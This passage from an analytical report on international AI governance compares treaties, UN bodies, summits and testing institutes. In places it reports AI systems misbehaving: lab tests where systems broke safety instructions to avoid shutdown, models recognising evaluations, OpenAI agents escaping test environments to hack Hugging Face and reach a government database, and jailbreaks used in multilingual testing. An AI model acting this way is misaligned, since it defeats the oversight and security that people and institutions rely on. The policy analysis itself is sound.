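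A binding treaty was supposed to improve on voluntary pledges. But PACE regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports, and CAIDP saw this as a potentially significant loophole. PACE then urged member states to close the gap by applying the whole convention to companies, according to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*.

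In the explanatory report, the drafters reply that every party must address private-sector risks, though the means can vary and may include voluntary measures. They also expected states that chose the looser option to do more as their own regulation developed. That could happen, but a state may also amend its declaration at any time, so a government that has promised to apply the full convention to companies can later switch to "other appropriate measures" without leaving the treaty. When it comes to regulating companies, the convention therefore protects less well against governments changing their minds than the general case for binding law suggests.

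Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty makes sense only in the context of the Council of Europe, and that this shaped how it covers companies. Human-rights treaties place duties on states, so it would have been unusual for the Council to regulate developers directly, as the AI Act does. This explains why the convention reaches companies through governments, but not why governments needed a choice about how much of it to apply to companies.

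### Security, defence and research

A state does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor carries them out. EU governments had reason to want this exclusion. EU law leaves national security to the member states and the AI Act exempts it, so a treaty without the exclusion would have gone further than their own legislation. The United States and the United Kingdom also had reason to want it, since they have large intelligence services and were unlikely to open them to review by a new treaty body.

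Civil-society groups campaigned against a blanket exclusion for national security. They had good reason, since the preamble condemns the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and censorship, and security services are among the most likely to carry out both. The drafters answered that other human-rights treaties still apply, so security activities that interfere with rights must pass the proportionality test. The convention covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian purposes when they are used for civilian ones.

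This reply is correct but incomplete. A person under surveillance keeps the right to privacy, and in Europe can go to the European Court of Human Rights. But she loses the convention's additional help, including the documentation and information she would need to discover that an AI system had singled her out. The convention also does not define "national security interests", and no international body can overrule a government that interprets the term too broadly.

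The exclusion of national defence is simpler and broader. None of the convention's duties apply to military AI, though international law, including the law of war, still applies. The drafters copied the wording of the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit.

A third exclusion has attracted less argument but may matter more for frontier models. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters expected the design and development of a released system to comply too, so a regulator could examine how the developer built it after its release.

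### Who has joined

The convention is not in force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but in late October the Dutch government's register for the convention still showed only one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. Even if four more ratifications had followed within days, the required waiting period would have delayed entry into force until at least February 2027.

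The treaty was first ratified six months after November 2025, so several websites are wrong to list that month as the date it took effect.

The EU's own approval was not especially contentious. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It helped that the treaty requires little of the EU beyond its existing laws. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the convention as a global baseline and the AI Act as a higher standard.

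None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, since the EU joined on their behalf. The three member-state ratifications still needed will therefore probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. When the treaty opened for signature, the Council's then secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said she hoped ratifications would follow "quickly", according to Eunews. Switzerland, which signed in March 2025, gives an idea of the pace. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss parliament would receive proposed changes to the law by the end of 2026. The public consultation, which comes before that step, is now planned for spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the Swiss communications office, OFCOM.

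The United States signed the treaty under President Biden in September 2024, on the day it opened for signature. The Trump administration has not ratified it, and in late October 2026 the register still listed the signature and contained no American declaration on private companies. Signing obliges a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but only until it makes clear that it won't join, and the American signature places no specific duty on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Ratification might still leave gaps, because Article 33 lets a federal country reserve the right to bind only its central government. On matters that belong to its states, it would then only have to encourage them to act.

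### How far it covers dangerous AI

The convention deals best with malfunctions that harm identifiable people, such as a biased recruitment tool or a faulty fraud detector. Article 12 calls for measures to promote reliability, and according to the explanatory report, developers should treat safety and security as core requirements throughout a system's life. Together with the testing duty and the remedies, these measures could catch many errors before release and give people a way to challenge errors that appear afterwards.

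Dangerous misuse fits the convention less well. Helping someone make a biological weapon plainly threatens the right to life, so a state could treat a model's ability to do this as a risk to human rights under Article 16 and require developers to test for it. However, the text doesn't explicitly require states to do so. The article focuses on a system's "context and intended use", which suits a tool for sorting job applications better than a general model whose worst uses are ones its developer never intended. The convention also sets no capability threshold at which a model needs extra safeguards.

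The clearest passage on loss of control is in the explanatory report. It calls for human oversight of AI systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights. Where appropriate, that oversight should include built-in limits that the system cannot override, and overseers with the authority and training to do their job. A government could base a serious rule on this passage, but the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The passage also concerns decisions about people, which an AI agent that copies itself to another company's servers may not be making.

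The research exclusion also matters because a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. A government could argue that testing a model capable of breaking into outside computers always has the potential to interfere with privacy, which would bring the test within the convention, but another government could just as reasonably disagree. In either case, Article 25 requires states to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks to rights and democracy, including those that arise in research. States could use these exchanges to warn each other about frontier models, though the treaty sets no deadline for a warning and doesn't require developers to tell their governments anything.

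The European Parliament seems to see room for an agreement stronger than the convention. In a resolution of 12 November 2026, eight months after approving the convention, it called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with consequences for global security. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) gives the vote as 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions.

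### The convention against the five tests

The convention's reach over frontier developers depends mostly on the EU and the United States. The EU can regulate foreign companies that sell there, but the AI Act already does this, so the treaty adds little. American ratification would add more, but there is no sign of it. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The same applies to India and to every country in Africa.

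Changing the text would also be slow, since every party must accept an amendment. The drafters meant that procedure mainly for fairly minor changes. For major ones, they suggested amending protocols, which are treaties that revise an earlier treaty. The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues. A separate treaty on frontier models could set out dangerous capabilities, tests and reporting deadlines, but states would still have to negotiate and ratify it, and it would bind only those that joined.

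The parties could partly fix the convention's weakness in technical expertise. The conference may propose ways to bring in specialists, and national oversight bodies must have the expertise they need. Access to models is harder to secure, because the convention doesn't require companies to give it to international evaluators. A state that wants its regulator to examine models before release must provide for that power in its own law.

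Once in force, the convention would bind its parties more firmly than the Hiroshima code binds companies. States could make no reservations except the one allowed for federal states, and they would have to report on what they had done. A government could leave on as little as three months' notice, but it would have to do so openly. It would be easier to stay in and ignore the treaty, because the conference can only recommend and persuade.

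Affected people would gain most, and more than they get from any G7 or OECD text. The woman whose benefits stopped would have a right to information and somewhere to complain. How far she could take her case would depend on where she lived. In Norway or Ukraine, she could go to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the national courts. It would judge her case under the 1950 convention, not the AI convention. In Canada or Japan, she would have no such court, and her remedy would depend on national law.

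## The case for including every country: the United Nations and China's new organization

Most countries can join the Council of Europe's convention only by invitation. Supporters of the United Nations, by contrast, think every country should help write shared AI norms from the start, because AI systems can harm people anywhere. Otherwise, they argue, the rules will lack legitimacy and many governments won't follow them.

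Advocates of including every country most often cite a figure from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set up a year earlier. The body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles. The seven G7 members had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. The count deliberately left out UN texts that nearly every government had already endorsed, so it measures only exclusion from smaller forums. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, omits that qualification and describes the 118 as outside any major initiative.

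The moral argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A UN press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, warned that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Leaving people out can also make safety rules worse. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives the example of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned a sentence about "intravenous antibiotics" into one about "intravenous insecticides". A developer that tests a medical chatbot only in English will miss this error, and a committee with nobody from the region may not think to require tests in other languages.

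Including every country may also make rules easier to enforce. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its files, and the developer cannot take it back. A criminal can then run the model on a server in almost any country, so stopping misuse depends on the police and regulators there. Their government has more reason to fund enforcement of a rule it helped write. This is plausible, but countries also comply for reasons other than a rule's legitimacy, such as staying off the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist.

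Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, make the fullest case for the UN. They concede that the G7 and OECD can move faster on technical standards, but their argument is about power. More than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI, and Camelli and de Mooij argue that rules written by a few states and firms will serve those who already have the hubs. In their view, only the UN can deal with safety, sovereignty and fair access in one place.

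### From UNESCO to the Global Digital Compact

The first text on AI ethics with nearly worldwide support came from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but parts of it are blunter than anything in the Council of Europe's treaty. For example, governments agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted this wording and still runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, so agreeing seems to have required little change. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

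The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, and China led the second, in July. Each country backed the other's text. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI.

The American text, resolution 78/265, is stronger on rights. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human-rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. States should also encourage developers to look for weaknesses and possible misuse before release. The resolution also addresses development. Its stated purpose is to use safe AI for the UN's development goals, and it calls for help for poorer countries.

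The Chinese text, resolution 78/311, is almost entirely about development. Under it, richer countries should help poorer ones with training, infrastructure and access to technology. States should also maintain a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a provision that is easy to read as a criticism of American export controls on chips. The resolution refers to human rights in general terms and contains no call to stop using systems that violate them. A government could support both texts without contradiction, and most did. But their priorities differed, and the same difference came up again in Geneva two years later.

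In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that ties AI governance to human rights, development and fairness between countries. They promised in it to create the two bodies that Guterres's advisers had recommended, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details, which the Assembly approved on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, again without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

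The resolution gave both bodies narrow jobs. The 40 members of the Scientific Panel write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, and may add short briefs on particular subjects. They present the report at the Global Dialogue, a two-day annual meeting where governments, companies and campaign groups exchange views but do not negotiate. Neither body may address military AI, and the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

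### The first Global Dialogue

Every UN member could attend the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 of the 193 sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke there, mostly about economic growth and getting more people to use AI, although some critics describe the United States as absent.

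The chairs had spent six months collecting opinions and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

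These rankings come from voluntary submissions, so they are not representative in the way a poll could be, but they fit what developing countries ask for elsewhere. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, calls for money and measurable progress on promises governments have already made.

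Some kinds of capacity-building also improve safety. The Scientific Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. If a donor pays to train evaluators in Kenya, the Kenyan government can check a model before using it in hospitals. A new data centre would do much less for safety, though it might do more for the economy. It isn't clear from the ranking which kind of help the governments had in mind, and this will matter a lot when someone has to allocate the money.

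The meeting produced a summary by the chairs, not an agreed declaration. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (UN ODET), lists four points on which the chairs saw views converging. One is that AI holds promise if countries build capacity and weigh the risks. Another is that wide gaps in infrastructure and skills still decide who benefits. A third is that no government or company can govern AI alone, and that the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet. The fourth is that protecting human rights, and children in particular, "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system. This is weaker than the American-led resolution of 2024, which every member state had accepted and which says human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout a system's life.

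In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups welcomed the meeting but complained that participants had discussed human rights unevenly, that women and Indigenous peoples had too little say, and that groups like theirs had few chances to talk directly with governments. They wanted companies and states to carry out human-rights impact assessments before using AI, and people harmed by a system to have a remedy within a clear time limit. They also proposed red lines, or uses that governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their list combines rights and safety more thoroughly than most government texts do.

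The campaigners trace their demand for bans to the 2024 resolution, but the demand goes slightly further than the text. Governments agreed to refrain from using certain systems, without promising to outlaw them or specifying which ones they meant.

A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has authorised none after that so far, so governments will have to decide whether the Dialogues continue.

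### A scientific panel that gives no advice

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour. The 40 members come from 37 countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the Panel.

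The Panel's members published a preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after they first met. They warn that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some already break them. To avoid being shut down, some systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring test result less informative. The members say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. They found more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use, but little evidence about whether any of them work.

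The Panel made no recommendations. At the report's launch press conference, a journalist asked whether an international body should examine new models before release, given that the United States had just withdrawn and then restored two of Anthropic's models. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to the United Nations transcript. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

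Avoiding recommendations is a sensible way to keep 40 people from 37 countries working together, and it probably helps the report gain acceptance in more countries. But Ressa also said that the prescribing would happen the following week at the Dialogue in Geneva, where participants do not negotiate. The Panel is leaving decisions to a body that has no power to make them. Its members also come close to making a recommendation themselves when they describe a UN platform for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists as "one promising option".

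A dispute over the Panel's independence began during the negotiations to create it. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel and more say in choosing its members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the final arrangement, members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

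The published report started a new argument about the Panel's independence. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report names the Panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation) but gives no amounts or conditions. The report also contains no declarations of members' interests, which other international scientific bodies routinely collect. The Panel's secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policies to promote. Tucker and colleagues also object that the members criticise developers for assessing their own models while relying heavily on evidence from developers, and that the report smooths over disagreements it was supposed to document.

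They say that none of this proves anyone has captured the Panel. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed it. Some safeguards exist, since the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. Still, publishing amounts and interests would be easy, and the Panel's influence depends on people in rival countries trusting it. The complaint about developers' evidence is harder to address, because outsiders have limited access to frontier models and a panel that refused company data would have much less to report.

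### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council held a briefing on AI safety on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Scientific Panel had just published a brief on how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. In the General Assembly's annual debate that week, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier.

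France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. Its officials argued that AI belonged in a body responsible for peace and security because advanced models make dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI's capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. President Macron had announced a platform for democracies at Évian three months earlier, so France was now backing both a small group and a universal one.

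China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's support for shared global governance with the American rejection of international controls. Fu's position on the role of the UN was close to Barrot's, but Barrot spoke mainly about controlling risk.

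The outside speakers made more specific proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and secure channels for warning other governments about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed building ways for states to check one another's claims.

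Amodei's first idea suits the Council because it can impose duties on every member state, while most UN bodies can only recommend. In 2004 it required all countries to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, without needing any country to ratify the requirement. A similar resolution could require states to make developers guard against AI-assisted weapons work. It would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The September meeting was only a briefing, so nobody put such a resolution to a vote.

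### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports the UN's work and is also building its own organization, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

The stated aims of China's new organization are mostly about development. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperating on innovation, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. The officials offer to help countries build AI capability at home and close what they call the "intelligence gap", and they contrast this offer with exclusive clubs. Safety is less prominent. An action plan that China's economic planning agency released at the same conference lists security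 governance as one of eight areas of AI cooperation.

These aims do not mention human rights, which fits Guey and colleagues' finding that forums open to every state put less emphasis on human rights. WAICO could add commitments on rights later, but governments that join for training and computing power will have little reason to ask for them. A government could use that help to run a clinic or to track its critics, and the stated aims do not distinguish between these uses.

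Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among experts who were unimpressed by the list of signatories. No Western country had signed and few African countries had, although the organization promises to help countries that others leave out. Some experts called the organization an exercise in appearances without clear commitments. They thought China had so far done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

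WAICO has made little visible progress since the signing. Chinese officials said in July that they were speeding up its creation, but Tanner and colleagues still called it a proposed organization in August and mentioned no voting rules, budget or programme for testing models.

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that China's action plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance, and argues that Beijing sees global institutions as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence. A new organization in Shanghai probably still appeals to China partly because China would be the host and by far the strongest AI power there, whereas at the UN it is one of 193 members.

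### Too slow, too weak or too open to authoritarian states?

The Stimson Center observes that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. The first Dialogue came 22 months after the Global Digital Compact, and the second will follow ten months later. The scientific work has moved faster than the diplomacy. The AI panel published a report within five months of its appointment and a brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after it happened, while the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each full assessment. Working this quickly gives outside experts less time to find mistakes, and it doesn't shorten negotiations, which have not begun.

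The Dialogue cannot begin them under its present mandate either. Aneja and Gupta argue that most of the harms delegates discussed in Geneva are already documented, and that the UN lacks the authority to turn more discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from well-established harms, and to set clear expectations of companies and governments for those harms, including mandatory disclosure.

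Before the meeting, Camelli and de Mooij had proposed that governments use the first two Dialogues to prepare a single "roadmap" with six annexes. One would set out common tests for frontier models, with shared categories of risk and thresholds for what developers must disclose. Another would set minimum standards for governments' own use of AI, covering audits and human oversight. Camelli and de Mooij point to climate change, migration and health, where scattered efforts advanced once governments brought them into one framework.

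Climate change is the most encouraging of these precedents and also a warning. Governments created the UN's climate panel in 1988 and agreed on a treaty in 1992, so a purely scientific body can lead to binding law within a few years, but global emissions then kept rising for decades. A roadmap for AI would also need a mandate to negotiate, which the Assembly has not given. September's request for a UN watchdog suggests that some governments would support such a mandate. One expert at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe saw a more modest role for the UN, coordinating other institutions' work like the conductor of an orchestra.

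Part of the worry about authoritarian influence is that many UN members are not democracies. CSIS notes that their involvement raises questions about how they may shape the process. At the Security Council, Russia's representative said that each state should decide at home how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should be between governments and rest on consensus. Such talks would give every government a veto and leave out the campaigners who raise human rights most persistently.

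So far, authoritarian governments have influenced what the UN leaves out more than what it endorses. China and Russia let the American-led resolution pass without a vote in 2024, including its passage on systems that violate human rights. The Scientific Panel has members from China, Russia and Iran, and its report still warns that concentrated AI power "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". But the Panel's members serve as individuals, and their governments did not have to approve that warning. Domestic surveillance, where many governments would have most to lose, was largely missing from the Geneva discussions, according to Aneja and Gupta. Democracies have also helped to exclude subjects, since few governments of any kind wanted military AI included.

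### Where the UN meets the five tests, and where it doesn't

The UN gives affected people a better chance of being heard, at least through their governments, than the G7 or the Council of Europe does. The consultations before Geneva also reached groups that rarely have access to G7 summits. But neither new body can take complaints, so people cannot seek a remedy from them. A person may be able to take a case about AI to the UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, but only against a country that has accepted this procedure. The United States and China have not accepted it.

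The United Nations has a mixed record on speed. The Panel can respond to an incident within months, while a negotiated text on frontier models would probably take years. A majority in the Assembly can act without unanimity, as it did when it appointed the Panel over American opposition, but it cannot make a reluctant government regulate its developers.

The Panel has wide-ranging expertise but no right to test models. Its members depend on published research, company reports and whatever developers choose to share. WAICO might one day have easier access to Chinese models, but its 29 signatories do not appear to have agreed on any testing.

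Follow-up is weak, though the UN already has a tool it could use. Under the Universal Periodic Review, other governments examine each member's human-rights record roughly every five years, and the campaign groups in Geneva suggested that states should use the review to account for how they use AI. The review suits surveillance or biased welfare systems, but it is much too infrequent for frontier models, which developers replace several times a year.

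The UN does better than any forum considered so far at including the governments whose conduct must change. The United States and China belong to the General Assembly and hold permanent seats on the Security Council, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sent their chief executives to speak there. But this hasn't given the UN any control over them. The American government opposes the project, and the companies attend as guests. WAICO has a narrower version of the same problem because it includes the government with authority over China's leading developers, but no government with authority over those in the United States.

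## The case for coalitions of willing states and companies: AI summits and joint declarations

AI companies can speak at the UN but have no text to sign there. Supporters of a looser approach want governments and developers to sign the same text. They argue that safety norms do not require a fixed group such as the G7 or the agreement of all 193 UN member states. They want the states and companies that are ready to adopt a few narrow practices now, such as outside testing before release, and to let others join later.

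Coalitions make most sense for practices that work with few participants. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, a warning is useful even when only three governments and four developers share it. But a limit on how dangerous a model may be fails if one capable developer doesn't join.

The landmine ban is an encouraging precedent. Campaigners won it after leaving a stalled negotiation, and Canada and other willing states finished the treaty in little over a year. Most countries eventually joined. But the United States, China and Russia never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear Russia. A coalition can spread a norm widely and still lose members that feel threatened by a powerful state outside it.

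### How the summits changed

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, including China and the United States, according to the list in Computer Weekly. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that developers had a particular responsibility to test them, but nobody promised a specific test. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release.

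The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most detailed promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assess a model's risks before and during training and before release. Each also promised to set thresholds, or levels of severe risk it would not tolerate without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

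Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Its staff test for this during training. If the model comes close to the threshold, they add safeguards and test again, and if the safeguards fail, the company has to stop. Each company chooses its own threshold, although it should consider the views of outsiders such as its home government. This weakens the promise, because two companies could keep it while accepting very different dangers.

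The companies also promised to assign responsibility for safety internally, protect unreleased models from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They agreed to publish their safety frameworks, except for details that were commercially sensitive or would increase risk. They have kept these promises unevenly.

Governments at the Seoul summit focused on the science of testing. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration with an annex on cooperation in safety research (reproduced in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024). China took part in the summit but did not sign.

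France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave more time to jobs, energy use and open models. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement supporting AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. British officials thought the text did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance, while US Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation.

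The United States rejoined the signatories at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where 86 countries, including China, signed the declaration. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but listed only voluntary initiatives, and critics found the text too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). Governments at Bletchley had started with the harm that a model might do, while those in New Delhi valued safe AI mainly as a way to win public trust and increase the technology's economic and social benefits, judging by Al Jundi's account.

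Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, spreading prosperity and encouraging trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti also wants developing countries to take part and governance to work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The published agenda does not commit the hosts to negotiating anything specific on frontier models, so whether the summit focuses on them would depend on what other governments propose.

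### The institutes that test models

The summits' most lasting result is a network of government institutes that study and test advanced AI. The British and American governments announced institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. Institute staff write tests, look for ways around models' safeguards, and in some cases examine models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

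Ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American institute had dropped "Safety" from its name. The United Kingdom coordinates the network.

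Joint tests are the core of its work. If a British and a Japanese institute get different results from the same model, a regulator needs to know whether the model behaved differently or the two teams used different methods. British, American and Singaporean experts tried to answer that question in the first exercise, which was mainly practice for testing together. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, ability to stick to a source text, and performance in several languages.

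Singapore led a second exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers asked two open-weight models to help with crimes, reveal private information and infringe copyright, and tried to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against the tricks. Automated grading was also sometimes wrong, so speakers of each language had to check it. These results support the UN panel's warning about Tigrinya, and a single English-speaking institute could not have produced them.

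In a third exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They found that seemingly minor testing choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets, can change its score. Governments would need to agree on such choices before a shared safety threshold could mean much.

The network has no power over developers. Its first two exercises used models that anyone could download, which made collaboration easy but left the problem of access unsolved. An institute that tests an unreleased model usually does so under its own agreement with the company, and the other members have no automatic right to the results.

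### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Its roughly 100 expert contributors summarise evidence and disagreements but, like the UN's Scientific Panel, make no policy recommendations.

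The report gives negotiators a common account of the evidence, so they do not have to settle the science at each summit. The first edition already described the UN panel's "evidence dilemma". The second edition warned that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. This matters for later promises about testing, because a developer could pass every agreed test and still release a dangerous model.

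However, agreement on evidence has not kept governments united. The United States supported the first edition of the safety report but declined to back the second. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which covers a wider range of subjects and has a stronger claim to represent every region. Both can be useful if the safety report keeps to technical detail, but governments will have to decide whether to pay two groups of scientists to review much of the same research.

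### Middle powers and the Call for Control

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of mostly middle powers tried to move the discussion back to frontier risks. These countries cannot match American or Chinese computing power, but they are affected by decisions made in both countries, as they were reminded by the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June. Many have no leading developer to protect, and they can talk to Washington and Beijing without seeming to act for either.

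Middle powers also have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory that AI computers need. Countries are also customers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the ability to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. A developer could refuse Barbados with little loss, but would find it much harder to refuse Canada, Japan and the EU if they set the same condition together.

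This argument works only if middle powers agree with one another, but their interests differ. France and Canada have AI companies to promote, Mistral and Cohere, as well as citizens to protect. Kenya needs computing power and trained evaluators more than either country does. A government that depends on the United States for defence may also hesitate to threaten an American developer.

Finland and Norway led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of 21 September 2026. The leaders of twenty countries, including Germany, Singapore, Kazakhstan and South Africa, signed it, as did the leader of the European Commission. The list of signatories in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) remains open to others.

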